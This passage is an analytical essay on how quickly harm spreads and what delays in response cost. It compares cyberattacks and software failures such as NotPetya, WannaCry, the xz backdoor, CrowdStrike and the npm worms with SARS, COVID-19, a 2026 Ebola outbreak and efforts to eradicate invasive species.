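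Other owners may not have known they had the vulnerable software, because Microsoft included a version of its database engine in several other products, including an edition of Office for developers. As with the office computers that Code Red infected, a bulletin for database administrators was unlikely to reach someone who had never knowingly installed a database.

When a worm finishes spreading in ten minutes, the only response people can carry out at their own pace is to install the patch beforehand. They have to do this between the release of the patch and the arrival of the worm, and in 2003 that interval was shrinking. Nextgov's *In need of a quick fix* (2003) contrasts Slammer, which arrived six months after the patch, with the Blaster worm, which appeared later that year within weeks of the announcement of the flaw it used.

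People did get faster at installing patches. In *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, Microsoft claimed that uptake of the patch for the flaw behind the 2004 Sasser worm was 300 percent higher than for Blaster's. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show what share of machines were protected. If one machine in ten had the Blaster patch when that worm arrived, a fourfold increase would still have left most machines open to Sasser.

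## NotPetya and harm spread by trusted software updates

Automatic updates remove most of the delay that left many machines vulnerable to Code Red and Slammer, because nobody has to read a bulletin or find time to install anything. They also let whoever controls the update server run a program on every customer's computers. NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world on 27 June 2017, got in through such a server.

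The server distributed M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. According to *The MeDoc Connection* by Talos, Cisco's security research group, about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used the program, as did foreign companies operating in Ukraine. Talos researchers studied the server's logs in the days after the attack.

### Ten weeks without detection

The intruders had stolen an administrator's credentials at the company that made M.E.Doc. They added a backdoor to the program, hidden code that let them send commands to computers running it. Talos found the backdoor in updates dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Customers had no reason to suspect these updates, and some never saw them arrive. Merck, an American pharmaceutical company, for example, had a server in Ukraine that checked for new versions automatically.

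Once installed, the backdoor contacted M.E.Doc's own update server every two minutes to fetch commands. It also sent the business's official registration number, so the intruders knew whose network they had entered. The security company ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) reports that these requests were the same as the program's regular update checks, except that they carried the stolen information in cookies, small pieces of data sent with a web request. Anyone watching for connections to suspicious servers would therefore have seen an accounting program contacting its supplier.

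The first known backdoored update came out 74 days before the attack. During that time, the intruders gained access to more and more companies without causing visible damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) lists 22 signs that staff at the shipping company Maersk would have had a better chance of noticing in the last five days. But the laboratory's analysts knew what they were looking for, and they concede that responding faster to such an attack would have been difficult.

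### Release and spread inside companies

On the morning of 27 June, an intruder logged in to the update server and took full control of it at 08:59 UTC. By 09:12 the server was passing customers' requests to a second server, outside M.E.Doc's network, which apparently replied with a command to run NotPetya. The last trace of this redirection is from 12:31. The intruder then restored the original settings, and someone wiped the second server that evening. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those three hours and twenty minutes.

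The attackers therefore ended the release themselves. Cisco's first responders reached Ukraine on the evening of 29 June, and Talos identified the key log entries on 1 July.

Server logs support Talos's account, in which the 22 June update contained only the backdoor and NotPetya followed on the 27th. Idaho National Laboratory says instead that NotPetya arrived with the update and lay dormant for five days. If Talos is right, a customer who searched for NotPetya on 26 June would have found nothing, even though the backdoor was already there.

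NotPetya spread automatically between machines on a company's network. It exploited a flaw in Windows using EternalBlue, a tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a hacking group in April. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, point out that NotPetya could use passwords from an unpatched machine to get into patched ones. A few unpatched computers could therefore expose the rest of a company's network.

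The best figures for NotPetya's speed come from Merck's lawsuit against its insurers. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and over 40,000 in the end. The figures are rounded, but neither side had an obvious reason to distort them, because the appeal was about the policies' wording.

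If NotPetya started on one machine at Merck, the number of infected machines doubled about every 6.8 seconds until it reached 10,000, slightly faster than Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The next doubling, to 20,000, took about three and a half minutes. With 40,000 machines to infect, the logistic equation would have predicted about ten seconds for that doubling. NotPetya had probably infected the best-connected parts of the network by then and was spreading more slowly through the rest. Even so, half of the machines it eventually infected were hit before most companies could have reached the right people by phone.

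The figures for Maersk are similar but less certain. Idaho National Laboratory, working from public sources that include talks by Maersk executives, reports that NotPetya spread through the company's network in seven minutes and disabled its computer systems worldwide in about an hour. Users saw what looked like a routine disk repair while the program encrypted their files. Maersk and outside specialists took three days to work out how the program operated.

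NotPetya spread abroad through private network connections between M.E.Doc's users and their business partners, according to ESET, and reached at least 64 countries. Unlike Slammer, it didn't search the wider internet for victims, and Cisco Talos found no component for doing so. The advertising group WPP lost only about 15 million dollars, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully integrated.

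### Damage, recovery and attribution

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid within hours. Paying could not restore their files because the program kept no usable record of the decryption keys, so victims had to rebuild their machines to recover.

How long Maersk took to recover from NotPetya depends on what counts as recovery. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported on 3 July that the company was reopening its key applications. Its chairman later described installing 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which worked on the rebuild, puts the recovery time at five weeks and the number of infected PCs at more than 60,000. These accounts may all be roughly right, because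 customers could book shipments long before the work was finished.

The financial estimates become less reliable as they cover more victims. Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) put the company's loss at 200 to 300 million dollars, and a former executive later put it at 350 million. Crosignani and colleagues put Merck's 2017 losses at about 670 million dollars, but ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim* gives the company's figure as more than 1.4 billion. Merck was making an insurance claim by then, so it had good reason to include every loss it could.

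Crosignani and colleagues identify eight large listed companies that reported losses totalling about 1.8 billion dollars. Using a statistical model, they estimate that these companies' customers lost another 7.3 billion in profits because orders and deliveries failed. The study's first version gave twice that figure, as Roland (2020) shows in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. The often-repeated worldwide total of 10 billion dollars is also an estimate. The study's two figures add up to nearly that amount, but this is probably a coincidence, because they leave out Ukrainian companies, hospitals and government agencies. Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies were affected in Ukraine.

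Some of the harm doesn't appear in company accounts. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the computer systems for cardiology, surgery and other departments for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month.

In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania notes in its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, that the charges are accusations and the defendants are presumed innocent. ESET (2018) had separately traced the outbreak to companies infected with a backdoor belonging to a group it calls TeleBots. The technical evidence for a single group therefore doesn't depend on the indictment, though it doesn't identify the people behind the group. In Merck's insurance case, the parties disputed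 who was responsible. The judges did not have to decide, because they held that the policies' exclusion for warlike acts would not cover such an attack even if a government had ordered it.

### WannaCry and the xz backdoor

WannaCry, a worm that also used EternalBlue, appeared on 12 May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and it searched the whole internet for vulnerable machines. Columbia SIPA (2022) estimates that it infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about four billion dollars in losses. British hospitals were among the victims.

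Before doing any damage, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut down. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address within hours of the outbreak and registered it for about ten dollars, hoping to count infected machines. He learned only afterwards that registering it had caused most copies of the worm to shut down.

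Like a general block, this was a single action that affected every copy that could reach the address. It needed no approval and no cooperation from the victims. But it worked only because the worm's author had included the check, which could easily have been left out. It also didn't decrypt any files or repair the flaw in Windows, and Columbia SIPA notes that millions of systems were still missing updates afterwards.

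Researchers found a kind of switch in NotPetya too. The program would not run on a computer that already contained a file with a particular name. But someone had to create that file on each machine before NotPetya arrived, so the discovery could not help companies that had lost their networks in minutes.

The xz backdoor of 2024 was closer to NotPetya in its method. XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became one of its maintainers. The versions released on 24 February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given its owner control of many servers through the software used for remote login.

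Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. The organisations that package Linux withdrew the affected versions within days, before most of these had reached the stable editions that companies run on their servers.

Freund's warning came 34 days after the first backdoored release, less than half of the 74 days that M.E.Doc's backdoor went unnoticed. Linux distributors try out new versions in test editions first, often for months, so servers did not install each version of xz as soon as it came out. If they had, the warning would have come far too late. M.E.Doc's updates went straight from the supplier to its customers. Freund could also read the source code of xz and work out what was wrong, whereas a M.E.Doc customer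 with a slow computer would have had little information to work with.

The delay before wide release made early discovery possible but did not guarantee it. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and a better-written one might not have slowed his logins enough for him to notice.

### CrowdStrike, a failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its product, Falcon, runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks, and frequent small updates specify what it should look for. The 19 July update referred to a 21st item of data, but the installed program supplied only 20. The program therefore tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows shut down as a safeguard. CrowdStrike's checks had failed to catch the mismatch before release.

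CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, which is an excellent response time for a harm of this kind. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, fewer than one percent of all Windows computers. But those machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, the kinds of organisation that buy CrowdStrike's security software.

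In this failure, every machine got the fault directly from CrowdStrike, at an average of more than 100,000 machines a minute if the 8.5 million are spread over the 78 minutes. A crashed computer did not crash any others, so the reproduction number was zero and the harm did not grow by doubling. Withdrawing the update at its source therefore stopped further harm almost at once, which no one could have done with Slammer.

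The corrected file did little for the machines that had already crashed, because many of them crashed again at every start before they could download it. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, as disks often are in well-run companies, they also needed the recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the faulty update. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

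CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the main program, and some had done so to protect themselves from a failure like this. But the small, frequent updates went to everyone at once, so even an administrator who followed a cautious policy could have had computers crash throughout the building.

### Worms in the npm registry

In September 2025 a worm combined central distribution with spread from victim to victim. It spread through npm, the main public registry of packages for the programming language JavaScript. A package is a piece of reusable code, and a typical program depends on hundreds of them, mostly written by people its developer has never met.

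The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, hid in packages on the npm registry. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained and released them as new versions, which other developers then installed. The worm's susceptible population was therefore people with permission to publish, and each one it reached could expose everyone who used that person's packages.

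The first infected package appeared on 14 September, and developers and security companies raised the alarm the next day. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Every copy had to pass through the registry to spread, so GitHub alone could apply a general block, whereas containing Code Red would have required providers to cooperate.

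GitHub also announced that it would replace long-lived publishing keys with ones that expire sooner. That change was still under way when a second version of the worm appeared in November. It infected nearly 800 packages, and stolen credentials turned up in more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories. This version ran before a package finished installing, so it could infect a computer even if the installation failed.

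Removing the packages took away the worm's means of spreading, but anyone who had copied a stolen key could still use it, including to publish another infected package. To prevent this, the owners had to find out which keys the worm had taken and replace them.

### The update dilemma

Automatic updates can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. If every machine installed patches automatically, suppliers could close the flaws behind Slammer and WannaCry within hours. WannaCry came out 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and Slammer left even more time, so even a fairly slow automatic system would have protected the machines they infected. But installing updates also let attackers into the systems of M.E.Doc's customers and crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers.

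Waiting before installing an update protects against faults that someone else discovers in the meantime, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for just as long. A delay of two hours would have avoided the CrowdStrike failure, a few days would have avoided most of the infected npm packages, and five weeks would have avoided the xz backdoor. No reasonable delay would have helped against M.E.Doc's backdoor, which nobody discovered for 74 days.

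Delaying an update also works only if someone else installs it first. If all of CrowdStrike's customers had held the update back for two hours, it would have crashed their machines two hours later. Suppliers can deal with this by releasing an update to a small group first, which CrowdStrike promised to do after the failure. Waiting can help against malicious code even if nobody runs it first, because specialists can inspect a new package in the meantime, but they have to recognise that the code is malicious.

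Crosignani and colleagues mention that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their other software. The hospital network that Slammer knocked out had done the same. But a firm can't tell in advance which patch it will urgently need or which update will cause damage.

Even after NotPetya, Cisco Talos advised companies with ties to Ukraine to make patching a priority. It also told them to keep programs like M.E.Doc on a separate network and give them only the access they needed. These restrictions limit what an update can reach if it turns out to be hostile. They would have suited M.E.Doc, since an accounting program doesn't need to connect to a company's cranes or warehouses. They are much harder to apply to a product like CrowdStrike's, which needs deep access to every computer it protects.

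## Epidemics that spread before they are noticed

The backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates did no visible damage for 74 days, so customers had nothing to report. Similarly, people with some infectious diseases can infect others before they feel ill. Differences in how much transmission happens at that stage largely explain why health authorities stopped SARS in 2003, after about 8,000 cases, but could not stop the related virus that causes COVID-19.

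### Generation time

The generation time of a disease is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Together with the reproduction number, R, it determines how quickly new cases double. If R is 2 and everyone infects others exactly one generation time after catching the disease, new cases double every three days when the generation time is three days, and every year when it is a year.

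In reality some people pass an infection on early and others late, which changes the formula:

```
everyone transmits at the same age of infection:
    doubling time = 0.693 × generation time / ln(R)

timing varies widely from case to case:
    doubling time = 0.693 × generation time / (R − 1)
```

*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives the formula for widely varying timing as an approximation. If R is 3 and the generation time is six days, cases double every 3.8 days with identical timing and every 2.1 days with widely varying timing. Variation speeds up growth because the early transmissions start new chains of infection sooner. This effect is also why the growth rate that Pellis and colleagues measured fitted such a wide range of reproduction numbers.

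### When isolating the sick is enough

Without a vaccine or a treatment, health authorities can isolate people who have symptoms and trace the people they may have infected. Fraser and colleagues found that whether this stops an outbreak depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who don't have symptoms yet or never develop any, which isolating the sick can't prevent.

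```
R with isolation = R × (1 − ε + ε × θ)
```

Here ε is the effectiveness of isolation, meaning the share of transmission after symptoms appear that isolation prevents. If isolation is perfect and begins the moment symptoms appear, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to R × θ. The outbreak then dies out if R × θ is below 1, which means θ must be below 1/R.

If each case would infect three others on average (R = 3), isolating patients as soon as symptoms appear can stop an epidemic only if less than one third of transmission happens without symptoms. If the share is 20 percent, each case infects an average of 0.6 others before isolation, and the outbreak dies out. If it is 50 percent, each case infects 1.5 others first, and the epidemic keeps growing even if doctors isolate every patient with symptoms immediately. The same threshold applied to blocking infected computers one by one.

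Isolation alone can stop an outbreak only if the share of transmission without symptoms stays within a limit, and that limit falls quickly when isolation is imperfect. The next table gives the limit, calculated from the formula.

| R | Perfect isolation | 90 percent effective | 75 percent effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% | cannot stop it |

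Delays in reaching hospital have a similar effect. If patients wait two days, the infections they cause in that time count towards θ, because isolation comes too late to prevent them. The value of θ therefore depends on the health service as well as the disease. Throughout the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, patients took two days or more to reach hospital, though the delay shortened as public announcements urged people to seek care early.

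Contact tracing can reach people before they fall ill. Using a mathematical model, Fraser and colleagues found that adding contact tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four where isolation was more than 90 percent effective. Neither measure helped much when a very high share of transmission occurred before symptoms or without them. They assumed that tracers found every contact immediately, and they left out differences in how many people each patient infects.

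### Why SARS stopped and COVID-19 did not

SARS patients carried the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, and Fraser and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of transmission by someone without symptoms. Even with assumptions chosen to maximize it, they put θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, below 11 percent. They estimated that R, the average number of people each patient infects in a susceptible population, was between 2 and 4 in Hong Kong. Even if R was 4, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would have reduced it to 0.44. If R was 3, isolation that was about 75 percent effective would have been enough to bring it below 1, the level at which an outbreak shrinks. A hospital system can achieve that without finding every patient.

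This explanation of SARS came after the outbreak. But Fraser and colleagues also estimated that θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, was 30 to 50 percent for pandemic influenza, and they predicted that it would be hard to control with isolation and contact tracing. The value for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, turned out to be in the same range.

*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate, based on 40 pairs of people in which one infected the other, that a third to a half of transmission occurred before symptoms. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated an R of 2.8 for England. At that R, isolating people when their symptoms begin can control the epidemic only if θ, the share of transmission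 that occurs before symptoms, is below 36 percent. If θ was a third, isolation would have had to be more than 96 percent effective, with no delay. If it was half, even perfect isolation would have left R at 1.4. Forty pairs is a small sample, but the estimate also leaves out people who never develop symptoms, and counting them would make control harder.

The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes an early simulation in which contact tracing and isolation stopped outbreaks with an R above 2.5 only when less than 1 percent of transmission came before symptoms. This limit is much stricter than the one for perfect isolation because the simulation included delays in isolating people.

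Isolating patients changes θ, the share of infections that occur before symptoms, so θ and R have to come from the same stage of an outbreak. Suppose that R is 3 and θ is 20 percent, so each patient infects 0.6 people before symptoms and 2.4 afterwards. If partial isolation halves the infections after symptoms to 1.2, R falls to 1.8 and θ rises to 33 percent, although the virus hasn't changed. Combining the new θ with the original R would suggest that even perfect isolation could barely hold the epidemic level, when it would in fact bring R down to 0.6. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation* therefore warns against using θ alone to judge whether an outbreak is controllable.

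### Spread that testing missed

Italy diagnosed its first locally acquired case of COVID-19 on 20 February 2020, in a critically ill young man in the north of the country. He hadn't travelled to an affected area and had no link to a known case. Until then Italy had reported only three cases, all in people who had come from Wuhan. *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19 cases and estimates of the reproductive numbers* recounts that doctors then tested people who had been in contact with patients and found the virus already spreading in several towns in Lombardy.

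Countries were mostly looking for infected travellers. *Early unrecognised SARS-CoV-2 introductions shaped the first pandemic wave, Sweden, 2020* reports that testing capacity in Sweden was limited, so the authorities concentrated on people returning from certain countries. This left out people who caught the virus within Sweden. Even among travellers, screening on departure and arrival detected only 34 to 54 percent of those infected in models cited by *Early Insights*.

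In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021) simulated how the virus spread within local populations around the world and how travel carried it between them. They concluded that it was probably spreading within communities in several parts of Europe and the United States by January 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. They estimated that by early March, surveillance was detecting only 1 to 4 of every 100 infections.

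If surveillance detects 4 percent of infections, the true number is 4.6 doublings ahead of the official count. If it detects 1 percent, the gap is 6.6 doublings. Cases in Europe doubled every three days before restrictions, so an official count in early March was about equal to the true number two to three weeks earlier. A minister who intended to act at a certain number of infections, but waited for that many confirmed cases, would have acted two to three weeks late.

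The dates in Davis and colleagues' study come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions about travel and transmission. Bedford, Greninger and colleagues had more direct evidence from Washington State. In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (2020), they compared 453 virus genomes from patients who tested positive there between 20 February and 15 March. Most of the genomes descended from a single introduction, rather than falling into the many unrelated groups expected if travellers had kept bringing the virus in separately. They used the genomes to date that introduction to late January or early February, which means the virus had spread locally for weeks before community testing began. The genomes came only from people who had been tested, however, so other chains of infection may have died out or gone unsampled.

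### What a week of delay cost

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a model of spread within and between American counties to data on reported cases, deaths and people's movements. They then reran the model as if the fall in transmission that followed distancing measures had come one or two weeks earlier. According to a Johns Hopkins review of an earlier version of the study (*Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*), a fall one week earlier would have prevented 54 percent of deaths up to 3 May 2020, and a fall two weeks earlier would have prevented 83 percent.

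Knock and colleagues modelled the epidemic in England, representing care homes, hospitals and the wider community separately. They estimated 48,600 deaths by 1 July 2020, after a lockdown that began on 23 March. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced that to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, while locking down a week later would have raised it to 132,800. The week's delay would therefore have added more than three times as many deaths as the earlier lockdown would have prevented.

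The lockdown began on the same date across regions, but the epidemic in London and the South East had started about two weeks earlier than elsewhere, so it was further along by then. London had more deaths per person in the first wave than England as a whole, despite its younger population.

In November 2025 the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett, adopted the estimate in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that locking down a week sooner would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 percent, or about 23,000. She called February 2020 "a lost month" and argued that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or, conceivably, unnecessary.

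The inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure. Humpherson, director general of the UK's statistics regulator, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the summary risked misleading readers about what the number referred to. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, conceded in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by the wider finding, which also rested on other evidence. Knock and colleagues gave a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

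The regulator's concern was about the week before the lockdown, when the government had already asked people to restrict their contacts voluntarily. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week, so stopping it a week sooner should prevent about 80 percent of the harm. The estimate of 23,000 is smaller than this would suggest, probably because it compares a compulsory lockdown with a week in which many people were already staying at home.

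*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* comes closer to that. In its simulations, bringing forward both the social distancing of 17 March and the lockdown removed a whole week of fast growth and cut confirmed cases by 74 percent. Part of the gap may also come from comparing cases with deaths. But anyone who quotes the harm done by "a week's delay" needs to say which measure came late and what people were doing in the meantime.

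The main objection to the American estimates also concerns voluntary behaviour. The Johns Hopkins review points out that Pei and colleagues attributed every change in behaviour to government measures, although many people stayed at home on their own initiative. It adds that people might not have complied as readily a week or two earlier, when the danger seemed smaller. The simulations estimate the effect of people reducing their contacts sooner, but can't establish that a government order would have made them do so.

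Studies that compare places directly have found less clear effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of a region's order shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day on average, though the effect was relatively strong in the regions that acted last. But the date of a peak is a poor measure of lives saved, because an epidemic can peak on the same day with many deaths or few. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) accused the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths at all.

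These objections cast more doubt on the claim that orders caused the whole reduction than on the case for acting early. Whether people stay at home out of fear or because the law requires it, fewer die in that wave if contacts fall by the same amount while there are fewer infections. The reduction in deaths is less certain over a longer period. Knock and colleagues noted that, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have become immune in the first.

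### Ebola in Congo, 2026

Ebola patients generally don't infect others until they have symptoms, so by Fraser and colleagues' condition Ebola should be easier to control than COVID-19. The Democratic Republic of Congo also has long experience of stopping it. Yet the outbreak that the government declared on 15 May 2026 had already been spreading for months, and it became the deadliest in the country's history.

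The dates below come from *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (Bos, 2026) and *WHO Says Congo's Fast-Moving Ebola Outbreak Started Months Before It Was Declared* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak begins, according to WHO's later analysis of virus genomes |
| 30 March | Fear spreads in the Mongbwalu area after a series of deaths, according to a later Red Cross report |
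| 24 or 25 April | A health worker from Mongbwalu develops symptoms, the first known case in the official timeline |
| 5 May | WHO learns of an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu |
| 15 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa confirms Ebola, and the government declares an outbreak |

The start of the outbreak is still uncertain. Investigators have looked at the funeral of a man who died in February, where relatives handled the body after its coffin was damaged, but they haven't established it as the source, according to The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected*. Even counting only from 30 March, people had been alarmed for more than six weeks before anyone identified the disease, while the international 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak.

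Doctors mistook some early Ebola cases for malaria or typhoid, which cause similar symptoms. The outbreak involved a rare type of Ebola virus, Bundibugyo, and the first tests were for a more common type. Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew report in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* that these tests gave false negatives. This was arguably worse than having no test, because a negative result gives doctors a reason to stop suspecting Ebola. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, blamed health workers' low suspicion for letting the disease spread further before containment began.

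Within days of the declaration, WHO had counted almost 600 suspected cases, and researchers estimated that there might be as many as 1,000. Contact tracers therefore had to start with hundreds of chains of infection at once, in a region with armed conflict and many displaced people. There was no approved vaccine against this type of virus. In August, 60 to 70 percent of new cases were still among people whom nobody had been monitoring. The disease spreads only after symptoms appear, which makes it easier to contain, but much of that advantage was lost because most patients could infect their families or carers before health workers knew to isolate them.

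Confirmed Ebola cases rose about 60 percent in four weeks, from 4,200 on 10 August to 6,757 on 7 September, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). COVID-19 cases grew far faster in early 2020. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 Ebola cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces.

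## Invasive species and the closing chance of eradication

Introduced plants and animals usually spread over years, which gives governments far more time than health workers had against Ebola. Governments can also sometimes remove every individual of a new weed or mussel, which is rarely possible with a virus, but only for a limited time. On Guam, the chance to eradicate the brown treesnake was lost at some point in the two decades after it arrived, before most people knew there was a snake to remove.

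Government agencies often explain this with the invasion curve, which plots the area a species occupies against time and has the same S-shape as the logistic curve. Before the species arrives, agencies try to keep it out, for example by inspecting cargo. While it occupies a few small sites, they try to eradicate it. Once there are too many sites to clear, they try to contain it. When it has filled most of the suitable habitat, they can only manage it over the long term by protecting particular places, such as a nature reserve or a water intake, for as long as someone is willing to pay. Under the policy of early detection and rapid response, agencies search for new species and try to remove them during the second stage, while they are few.

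The curve is a management diagram, not a measurement. Its axes usually have no numbers, so an official can't use it to work out how many hectares are too many or how many years are left. A well-known version from the Australian state of Victoria gives returns of 100 dollars for each dollar spent on prevention, 25 for eradication and at most five for long-term management. One set of ratios probably doesn't hold for rats, thistles and mussels.

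### How large is too large

In a chapter of *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined the records of California's agriculture department, which tried to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species between 1972 and 2000. The department considered a weed eradicated from a site when its staff had found none there for three years in a row.

| Area over which the weed was scattered | Eradicated | Still under way | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, still under way |
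|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

The department had cleared 16 of the 22 infestations of up to one hectare, about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares, and about a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Later summaries have overstated the first result. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), a digest by the European plant protection organisation EPPO, says that eradication below one hectare was "almost always possible". Rejmánek and Pitcairn wrote "usually", and most of the successes were on patches smaller than four tennis courts. However, the department was still working on the other six small infestations and may have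 cleared some of them later.

At the paper's rough rate of 96 dollars per work hour, a successful eradication cost about 6,000 dollars in the smallest size class and about 177,000 dollars in the 101 to 1,000 hectare class. The department had spent an average of about four million dollars on each infestation above 1,000 hectares without completing the eradication.

Even the three successes above 100 hectares did not involve removing a large population. In each case, workers searched a wide area for a few scattered plants and treated less than one hectare in total.

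One thousand hectares is not a natural limit, though. The department spent far fewer hours per hectare on its large infestations than on its small ones, and Rejmánek and Pitcairn took this as a sign that more effort might have cleared some of them. They cite an Australian programme against a weed called kochia, which had infested 3,277 hectares. In eight years the programme cleared 98 percent of the affected properties with about 15,500 hours of work, a little over a third of the hours California had spent on each of its largest infestations. By contrast, a programme in North and South Carolina against witchweed, a parasite of crops, was still unfinished after 45 years and more than 250 million dollars, though it had reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28.

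Plants are especially hard to eradicate because of their seeds. As EPPO notes, a weed is eradicated only when no viable seeds remain in the soil, and the seeds of some species survive for many years. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* lists infestation size and long-lived seeds as the most commonly cited predictors of the outcome, after the ability to stop the species from coming back. If workers arrive one season late and the plants have already dropped their seeds, they may have to keep returning for many years.

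### Whether a fast reaction helps

*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) examined 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Of these campaigns, 66 succeeded. The extent of the infestation predicted the outcome, with local campaigns doing better than regional or national ones. How quickly a campaign started did not predict the outcome, even though acting sooner should improve the odds if infestations grow and small ones are easier to remove. Being on an island or having a plan ready did not predict it either.

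This result is awkward for the case for early detection and rapid response, but its meaning depends a good deal on how the researchers measured time. They counted the months from the organism's arrival to the start of the campaign or, when the arrival date was unknown, as it often is, from the first record. Suppose one beetle population is a month old when an inspector finds it and another is ten years old, and both campaigns begin four weeks after discovery. If the arrival dates are unknown, both have a reaction time of one month, and the ten years before the second discovery are reflected only in the size of that infestation.

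Time may therefore have part of its effect through size. There is some evidence against this, because the four factors in the study were only weakly correlated with one another (below 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match). But this evidence covers only recorded reaction times, not the years before the first record. Three-quarters of the campaigns had also begun within a year, which left few slow ones for comparison.

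The statistics are also consistent with a real effect of reaction time. On the common scale that Pluess and colleagues used, the estimate for extent was −0.56, meaning that campaigns against larger infestations did worse. For reaction time it was −0.17, with a plausible range from −0.57 to +0.23. The 136 campaigns were too few to tell whether slow reactions were harmless or about as damaging as a large infestation.

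Time since arrival is also an unreliable measure of an infestation's size, because species spread at very different speeds. A patch of weeds that advances ten metres a year in every direction covers one hectare after less than six years, but needs about 56 years to cover 100. If birds or vehicles carry seeds to new places, where they start patches that also grow, the total can reach 100 hectares much sooner. A two-year delay might be harmless in the first case but rule out eradication in the second, and averaging the two cases would hide this difference.

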